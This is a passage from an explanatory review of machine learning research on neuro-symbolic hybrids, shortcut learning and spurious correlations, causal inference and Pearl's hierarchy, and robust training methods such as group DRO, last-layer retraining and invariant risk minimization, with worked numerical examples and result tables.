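The best-known evidence that hybrids save data comes from the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, or NS-CL, the system behind the figures that Jiayuan Mao gave to Nature. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A typical question is "How many cubes are behind the sphere?" NS-CL answers it in four steps:

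1. One neural network finds the objects in the image, and another describes each object as a list of numbers.
2. For each attribute, such as shape, a further network turns that description into a vector and compares it with a learned vector for each concept, such as "cube".
3. A parser, also a neural network, translates the question into a program: count(filter(cube, relate(behind, filter(sphere)))).
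4. Ordinary code runs the program from the inside out.

The second step gives a probability:

P(cube) = σ((s − γ)/τ)

Here s is the similarity between the object's shape vector and the vector for "cube", γ and τ are constants, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the image contains a sphere, a red cube behind it and a blue cube in front. The innermost filter might give the three objects probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.02 of being the sphere. The "behind" operation then gives them probabilities of 0, 0.97 and 0.03 of being behind it. The last two objects are almost certainly cubes, so the outer filter leaves those numbers nearly unchanged. They add up to 1, which is the answer.

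NS-CL learns from images paired with questions and answers, without labels for colors or shapes. The code that runs each program works with probabilities, so errors in the answer can be traced back through it to adjust the concept vectors. The parser, which turns questions into programs, has to make a series of discrete choices, so it learns by trial and error instead, with a reward of 1 when its program leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise.

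The researchers compared NS-CL with MAC, a neural network that learns to reason by shifting its attention around the image, and with TbD, which had also trained on 700,000 worked-out programs.

| System | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |

NS-CL's advantage over MAC comes mostly from its built-in code for counting and comparing, which MAC has to learn from examples. Finding objects does not explain the advantage, because giving MAC the outlines of the objects barely helped.

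In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) report that the hybrid led by only 14 points when trained on 10% of the data, perhaps because they used different baselines. Mao did not give Nature a neural model's score to compare with the hybrid's 92% on 1% of the data.

The saving in data required a good deal of manual work. People designed the language for the programs, coded every operation, and specified attributes such as shape and color. They also arranged the training in four stages from easy to hard, which Mao and colleagues found essential. The object detector learned from 4,000 extra images with a box around each object, and the network that describes the objects was separately pretrained on photographs.

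CLEVR also suits this design unusually well. Its creators generated the questions from programs, so a language of filters and counts matches how they were made. On photographs with questions written by people, NS-CL performed only about as well as MAC and a simpler neural network. The method clearly needed less data than the neural systems of 2018 on a task whose structure people already knew, but it has not shown the same saving over a modern pretrained model.

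### A robot with an explicit plan

Built-in structure is more promising for robots, because demonstrations are expensive and not available in bulk online. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit plan to VLA-Adapter, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements.

NS-VLA uses a hand-written grammar to break instructions into steps. It splits "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into three: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer, and close the drawer. The grammar covers seven actions: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. The network receives the full instruction and the current step. NS-VLA moves to the next step only when a small network predicts that the current one is complete and the gripper's state satisfies a fixed rule. After a pick, for example, the gripper must have closed,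 but with its fingers still apart, which means that it is holding something.

Splitting tasks this way saves data because different tasks share steps. Demonstrations of putting a bowl in a drawer and a mug on a plate both include picking up an object, so the network can learn that step from both. Zhu and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and gave every system five demonstrations per task, a tenth of the usual number.

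| Test | VLA-Adapter | NS-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| LIBERO tasks with several steps | 29.3% | 42.0% |
| Altered versions, such as new lighting or wording | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| Real robot arm, 100 trials each | 40% | 60% |

The comparison is not quite equal, because NS-VLA also practiced in simulation and learned from its successful attempts. In a separate test on the multi-step tasks, removing this practice cut its success rate from 40.6% to 28.2%, close to VLA-Adapter's average. Tracking the plan during use contributed only 2.6 points.

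The plan may have helped indirectly by giving NS-VLA successes to learn from during practice. NS-VLA succeeded in 195 of 640 practice attempts, while VLA-Adapter failed all 640. But that copy of VLA-Adapter may have come from an unlucky training run. The version of NS-VLA without step-by-step instructions scored 0% on the final test, far below VLA-Adapter's average over three runs. When both systems learned from demonstrations alone, NS-VLA finished at 51% on the validation tasks and VLA-Adapter at 34%. VLA-Adapter's test scores had a standard deviation of about 26 points between runs, so three runs are too few to say how large the benefit is.

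The results on the real robot are also hard to attribute to planning. NS-VLA led by 20 points both on simple picking tasks and on tasks that combine picking and placing. When a plan has only one step, NS-VLA works exactly like the network underneath it, so its lead on picking must come from what the network learned in training rather than from following a plan during the task.

### Where built-in structure still saves data

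Built-in structure is most useful when people can list the necessary operations in advance and examples are hard to collect, as is true of robot tasks with several steps. A grammar for seven actions takes little work to write, and the robot can still succeed when the grammar makes a mistake. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, a reworded instruction ended with "make sure its closed", and the grammar produced a plan with no step for closing the drawer. The robot completed the task anyway, presumably because the network still received the full instruction.

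The case is much weaker for ordinary language and photographs. Pretrained models already have much of the knowledge that people would otherwise write down, and people would have to describe far more than seven actions. Rules can also reduce accuracy. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that symbols should be used only where they help. She called Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

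Puzzles and games are somewhere in between. The models of mid-2026 learned new games from limited experience with the help of programs they wrote themselves, and people had to supply only the procedure for testing and using those programs. Mao hopes that future systems will invent their own symbols and algorithms, which would remove most of the manual work that made NS-CL so specialized.

A network whose structure lets it learn from less data can still rely on the wrong features. Mao and colleagues also trained NS-CL on scenes where every cube was gray, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. It learned to tell the shapes apart by their color and did poorly when the colors were swapped. It handled the swap only after the researchers gave it separately pretrained networks for shape and color and kept those networks fixed.

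## Why training rewards correlations

NS-CL learned to recognize cubes by their color because color gave the right answer in every training scene. The training procedure did not penalize this, since a rule about color reduced the training error as much as a rule about shape would have.

The general name for this kind of training is *empirical risk minimization*. It means choosing, out of all the models a program considers, the one with the lowest average error on the training data:

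average error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. For a language model, yᵢ is the next token. Gradient descent minimizes the formula only approximately. The formula doesn't depend on why a feature predicts the answer, so a feature that is predictive only because of how somebody collected the photographs can lower the loss as much as a real cause.

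### When the best predictor follows the background

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and the training set has equal numbers of each. The background matches the animal 95% of the time, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The visible shape points to the right animal only 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. For a given animal, the two clues are independent, so a misleading background doesn't make a misleading shape any more or less likely.

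The best way to combine such clues is to add their log odds:

- Background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
- Shape: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

If both clues point to a cow, the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. If the animal looks like a cow but stands on sand, the total is 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.75, and the probability of a cow is 32%. The best predictor therefore predicts "camel". It follows the background whenever the clues conflict, and it is right on 95% of photographs like those in the training set.

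On pictures with random backgrounds, the model still relies on the background, so its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. A rule that used only shape would have stayed at 90%, but it would not have been selected in training because it makes twice as many errors on the training photographs. More photographs from the same source would not help, because the background rule would still be right on 95% of them and the shape rule on 90%.

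The same thing has happened in medicine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical markings, which doctors had drawn in ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors sometimes based that judgment on information that was not in the photograph, so the best predictor on those photographs had to use the ink. But a program that helps with diagnosis will usually see a lesion before any doctor has marked it.

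### When several rules fit equally well

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions. In the cow example, the shortcut has a lower training error than the intended rule, but often the two rules have the same training error.

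Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would separate them: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere.

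Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. Such a test cannot reveal this kind of shortcut, because the accidental pattern is in the test examples too. Animal experiments can mislead researchers in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by color, which rats see poorly, but were using the smell of the paint.

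When several rules fit the training data equally well, gradient descent seems to find the simplest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which every example was a list of numbers. One number separated the two classes with a single cut, since it was positive for one class and negative for the other. Each of the other numbers also separated the classes perfectly, but this took four cuts because the classes alternated in five bands. Networks of several types used only the easy number. Scrambling all the others left the networks' predictions unchanged, even when there were 249 of them, while scrambling the easy one reduced accuracy to chance.

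The researchers then made the easy number unreliable, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the harder numbers still allowed 100%. The networks kept using the easy number and got about 95% on new examples. After the researchers removed it, the same networks learned to use the harder ones and reached 100%. The shortcut did not minimize the training objective here, so the preference for it must come from how gradient descent searches.

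These datasets were built to make "simple" easy to define, but it is much harder to say which features of a photograph are simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a rigorous definition and establishes the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. This preference for simple features may help explain why large networks do well on ordinary test cases, but it could do harm after a distribution shift.

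Chance also affects which model training produces. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is the standard model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. If the observed rate is 0.2, the disease could have β = 0.3 and D = 10, or β = 0.7 and D = 2. Modelers cannot distinguish the two from the early data, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second.

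To look for this in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Copies of a larger classifier with far more pretraining averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones, but the standard deviation was still about eight times as large on the pixelated ones.

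Language models of the time varied in the same way. The team trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all did about equally well. But their associations between gender and professions followed US employment figures to very different degrees, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

Underspecification and the cow example need different remedies. Every well-trained copy of the cow classifier would rely on the background, so the developers would have to change the data or the objective. If the training procedure is underspecified, some copies may already behave well, and the developers need a test to identify them.

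### Hospitals in place of pneumonia

Chest X-rays provide some of the best evidence of shortcuts in real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health and a network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from the other two.

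The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the network's 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733. A network can detect the hospital from an image, since another one trained to do so was right on more than 99.9% of images from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most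 regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had the same number of patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
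|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored at familiar hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is statistically significant in every row except the first. Networks trained at only one of the hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained.

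In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that recent COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed in new hospitals. They blamed the way developers had assembled the training images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this explanation. In COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, differences in sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate positive from negative images, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had no such differences.

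DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result at a new hospital does not prove that a model has learned the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could pass a test at any of them and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

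### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models learn from far more varied data, but they also pick up accidental patterns. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the link between grammar and topic. If many geography questions in the training data share one sequence of parts of speech, a model may treat that sequence as a sign of geography, and the association can override what the words mean. Shaib first produced the effect by training OLMo-2 models on artificial data, and it lowered their performance on questions about entities. Shaib then tested finished models, including GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, on part of a public collection of instructions and found the same effect.

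Those models are no longer current, but a similar case occurred in Karvonen and colleagues' 2026 experiment, when Gemma-3-27B misread the function with parameters named "max" and "min". Such names are usually useful clues to what a program does, which is presumably why the model relied on them, but this function was an exception.

More varied training data makes many shortcuts less reliable, so a model is less likely to learn them. Some shortcuts remain because the associations behind them hold in almost everything people write. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large datasets contain systematic biases. Current models fail on fewer ordinary cases, but the training objective still rewards correlations.

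### Seeing, intervening and imagining otherwise

Shortcuts fail when conditions change, and what happens when somebody changes something is a causal question. The table shows Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, with aspirin examples from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020).

| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
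| Seeing | How likely is a headache to pass among people who took aspirin? | P(Y given X) |
| Intervening | Will my headache pass if I take aspirin? | P(Y given do(X)) |
| Imagining otherwise | My headache passed after I took aspirin. Would it have passed without it? | P(Y had X been different, given what happened) |

The expression do(X) means that someone sets X from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of just observing its value. Empirical risk minimization on observed data trains a model to predict outcomes from observed values of X. People often want to know what would happen if they set X themselves, and the answers to these two questions can lead to opposite conclusions.

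A standard example uses data that Charig and colleagues published in 1986 on 700 patients with kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was a less invasive procedure.

| Treatment | Success, small stones | Success, large stones | Success, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% (273 of 350) |
| B | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% (289 of 350) |

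B looks better overall, although A did better on both small and large stones. This is because large stones are harder to treat, and patients who had them mostly received A. A model given only the treatment would correctly predict more successes among patients who received B. But a hospital that therefore gave everyone B would cure fewer people.

To estimate what would happen if everyone received the same treatment, the calculation has to weight the two stone sizes by how common they are among all patients, not among those who happened to receive that treatment:

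P(Y|do(X)) = Σz P(Y|X,z) P(z)

Here Y is success, X is the treatment and z is the stone size. Small stones make up 51% of the 700 cases and large ones 49%, so the results are:

- A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.83
- B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.78

The order has reversed. The formula is correct only if nothing besides stone size affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors had also sent older patients to one treatment, the estimate would still be biased.

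The case for this adjustment depends on knowing that patients have their stones before treatment begins, a fact that is not in the table. Suppose the table had the same figures but recorded, instead of stone size, something the treatment can change, such as whether the patient's blood pressure was low or high the next day. If nothing else influenced the choice of treatment, the unadjusted comparison would then be the right one, because the effect on blood pressure is part of what each treatment does, and B would be better.

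### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. According to their *causal hierarchy theorem*, data from one level are almost never enough to answer all the questions at a higher level. Here "almost never" means that a causal system picked at random, from any smooth distribution over such systems, has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and intervening, because one can always construct another system that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

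Even a perfect experiment can't always show what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Suppose half the patients in a large randomized trial survive, both among those who take the drug and among those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of all patients and kill the other half. The trial would give the same result in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case and lived without the drug in the second.

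The theorem applies to any learner that only observes, though it is sometimes cited against deep learning. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) confirmed that it holds for neural networks, even though they can approximate any function. It also holds for symbolic programs. A program that learned IF-THEN rules from the kidney-stone table would have no way to choose between the same two explanations. A causal model gives the right answer only because someone has added an arrow from stone size to treatment. Hybrid systems can conveniently store such knowledge, but adding symbols to a system does not produce it.

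The theorem also doesn't rule out learning about causes without experiments, as Bareinboim and colleagues themselves stress. Much of the research in their field is about which assumptions let people calculate an intervention's effect from observations, as in the adjustment for stone size.

Defenders of deep learning also reasonably reply that modern systems learn from more than observations, because text is full of reports of interventions. A language model trained on reports of randomized trials can learn which treatment worked better, and one trained on text about childhood can learn why height and vocabulary rise together. The model is still only learning to predict text, but the content of these sentences comes from Pearl's second level. The limit then applies to questions that no experiment in the text has answered and that known causes do not settle. Researchers have directly tested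 the separate question of how far language models can work out new causal answers instead of repeating ones from their training text.

AI agents can also intervene for themselves. A coding agent that changes one line and reruns the program is doing an experiment, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the second level. But an agent can learn from its experiments only about things it can change, so practicing on software won't teach it about the side effects of a drug.

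### What agents that adapt to every shift must know

Critics of deep learning often claim that an AI system needs a causal model to cope with new conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent makes nearly the best possible decision under a large enough set of distribution shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds for any architecture and training method.

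A small example shows the main idea of the proof. A program must predict whether a lawn is wet and gets a point if it is right. Turning on the sprinkler makes the lawn wet 80% of the time. Someone then changes the conditions by turning on the sprinkler with probability q and otherwise drying the lawn completely. The program is given q but cannot observe what happened. The chance of a wet lawn is 0.8q, so the best answer changes from "dry" to "wet" when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625.

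Someone who does not know how well the sprinkler works can find out by varying q and noting where the program's answer changes. If it changes at q = 0.625, the sprinkler's effect must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The program could not have changed its answer at exactly the right point without that information. Repeating this with other interventions can show how each variable that matters for the score depends on its causes.

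If a slightly worse program changed its answer only at q = 0.65, it would lose at most 0.04 points per round, and the outsider's estimate of the sprinkler's effect would be slightly off, at 0.77. Richens and Everitt call the loss compared with the best decision *regret*. They prove that when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model is at most proportional to it. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret.

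The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and with random mixtures of those interventions.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the conclusion also covers agents that manage without being told.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
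- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score. This is true of a classifier but not of a robot.

Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could work without the last assumption, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that extends it in this way. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that can achieve many goals in one environment, instead of one goal in many environments.

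The theorem requires an agent to handle every shift, which no real system does, so it doesn't show that current models contain complete causal models. An agent that handles fewer shifts may need only part of a causal model. The cow classifier, for example, could stay accurate under any change of background by ignoring the background, without a model of why cows stand on grass.

The result partly supports both sides of the dispute over hybrids. The critics are right that an agent needs causal knowledge to be fully robust. But engineers may not have to build that knowledge in, since a neural network that became robust through training alone would also have acquired it. The knowledge might be spread across the weights in an unreadable form. In principle, people could extract it by querying the agent about many shifts, which would also help with opacity. Richens and Everitt have tried this only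 in simulated environments with two hidden variables.

The theorem also does not establish whether ordinary training can produce such an agent. If the training data fit several causal models, as the kidney-stone table does, optimization cannot identify the right one. Richens and Everitt cite an encouraging result from 2022, in which a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers changed that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training distribution. But Othello has fixed rules and no hidden causes, so this kind of knowledge is much easier to learn there than in a hospital.

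## Causal and robust training methods

Ordinary training lets a network rely on any feature that predicts the answer, such as the background in a photo of a cow. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this. The methods differ mainly in how much people must already know about the data. Some require a label for the misleading feature on every example, while others require almost no prior knowledge.

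### Training for the worst group

The easiest case is one where people know which feature is misleading and can sort the training data by it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test for this case called Waterbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background usually matched the bird:

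| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right, but it is wrong about every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all 4,795 images, and the 56 waterbirds on land barely affect that average. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead:

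loss = max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

To do this, the program gives each group a share of the attention, starting with equal shares, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick an image from one of the groups and measure the network's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's share by e^(η · loss), then rescale all the shares so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on that image, with a step proportional to the group's share.

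If η is 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's share by 22% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 raises it by only 1%. Groups with high loss therefore count for more in training until the network improves on them.

With standard settings, this helped only moderately on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color correlates with gender. The networks had memorized the training images, so the loss was close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorization by stopping training early or using much stronger weight decay (10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds). They also made an extra allowance for small groups, which networks memorize most easily.

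With the best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, at 93.5% instead of 97.0%, because the background is a useful clue on most of the images. A simpler method, which draws equally often from each group, reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy. On a language task where words such as "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 11 points, but the simpler method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

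Group DRO works well when its demanding requirements are met. Someone has to suspect the misleading feature in advance and label every training example for it. That would have been easy for the pneumonia classifier, since hospitals know where they took their X-rays, but harder for the skin cancer classifier, whose developers would first have had to suspect the ink.

### Retraining only the last layer

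A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. In the cow example, the best predictor gave the background a weight of 2.94 and the animal's shape 2.20, so the background determined the prediction whenever the two disagreed. If both features are kept but the weights are refit on photographs in which the background matches the animal only half the time, the background's weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the shape's stays at 2.20. This raises accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds from 50% to 90% without the network learning any new features.

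Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that this works on real networks. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the result for group DRO. Their ordinary network did better than the one in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, so the two improvements are not directly comparable. On three other datasets, the method was about as good as group DRO or a little worse. It needs group labels only for the small balanced set, and the retraining takes minutes.

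The earlier layers must therefore have learned to recognize the birds. To check this directly, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was only 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds in those images with plain gray, the same network scored 94%, almost as well as one trained on gray backgrounds.

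These networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so they may have learned a good deal about birds before any training on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result in networks without pretraining. Each test image had an easy half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder half, such as a coat or a dress. In the training images, the harder half always agreed with the label, and the easy half agreed with it 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, depending on the version. Some networks scored 0% when the halves conflicted, yet still contained enough information about the harder half for a new last layer to classify it well. The exception was the hardest version, which used photographs of cars and trucks and an easy half that always agreed with the label.

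This affects how to interpret Shah and colleagues' experiments, in which scrambling the harder features did not change a network's predictions. The networks did not use those features, but they may still have represented them.

Retraining only the last layer cannot fix every problem. Image classifiers of that period tended to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When the two indicated different objects, a standard network went by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

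### Learning from several environments

Often nobody knows which feature is misleading, but the data come from several places or periods. An *environment* is a set of examples collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital's X-rays. A feature that predicts the answer equally well in every environment is more likely to keep doing so in a new one.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, or IRM. Suppose the background matches the animal in 80% of photographs from one country and 95% from another, while shape is 90% reliable in both. The best weight for the background is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first country and 2.94 in the second, so no single weight is right for both. The best weight for shape is 2.20 in both countries. IRM looks for features that allow one classifier to be the best possible in every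 environment:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

Φ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, w is the classifier that uses them, and Rₑ is the average error in environment e. Solving this exactly is very difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty:

loss = Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

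In this version, Φ is the whole network and w is a number that multiplies its output. The slope measures whether the error in an environment would fall if the output were slightly larger or smaller. A cow classifier that gives the background a compromise weight is penalized in both countries, because the weight is too high for the first and too low for the second, while a classifier that uses only shape gets no penalty.

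Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, in which a network must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that reads every digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time. They then colored the digits red or green so that the color matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

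| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came close to the 75% ceiling without any information about which feature was misleading. The result is striking, but the dataset has only one misleading feature, with two possible values.

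In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many training environments IRM needs. They assumed that the data contain some features whose relationship to the label never changes and d others whose relationship to it varies between environments. In the simplest case, where the features combine linearly, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, it relies on the changeable features, even with unlimited data from each environment.

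To see why, suppose two misleading clues, background and lighting, each give a score that is positive for cows and negative for camels, with the same amount of random noise everywhere. The table gives the average size of each score.

| Environment | Background | Lighting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither clue is stable by itself, but their sum is stable across the first two countries. A classifier that uses the sum passes IRM's test there, although neither clue has anything to do with the animal. Photographs from the third country show the problem, because the sum is not stable there. A real image may have hundreds of features that vary with the place, the camera and the season, but few datasets come from hundreds of environments.

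The prospects are worse for neural networks, which are nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is always a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM objective, matches the ideal predictor almost perfectly on training data, and still behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments far from those in training. If the misleading correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is almost zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but the objective does little to steer training away from one. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the penalty version of IRM can also miss even simple stable relationships and is sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

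### Ordinary training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, soon published much less favorable evidence about it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new conditions, including IRM and group DRO. Their test collection, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into several domains (another word for environments). They trained 45,900 networks in total, holding out one domain at a time and training on the rest. Every method used the same network architecture and got the same amount of tuning.

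Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains, compared with 67.2% for the best special method and 66.0% for IRM. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. On four standard datasets, their ordinary networks also beat the best published results for special methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mostly to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images, for example with different cropping or colors). Earlier comparisons had used weaker baselines.

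DomainBed also showed how much depends on the choice of settings, such as the size of IRM's penalty. These are the average accuracies on Colored MNIST when each of its three environments takes a turn as the hidden one:

| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on spare images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy on images from the hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

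IRM has a clear advantage only in the second row, where the settings were chosen by testing models under the new conditions. Such testing requires much of the knowledge that IRM is supposed to make unnecessary. When settings are chosen using only images that resemble the training data, the models that rely most on color score best and their settings are selected.

The benchmark tests general robustness better than it tests reliance on shortcuts. In most of its datasets, the style of the picture changes between training and testing, for instance from photographs to cartoons, but no feature's correlation with the label reverses. Colored MNIST is the exception. A network can fail on cartoons simply because it has never seen one, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why anyone would expect it to succeed.

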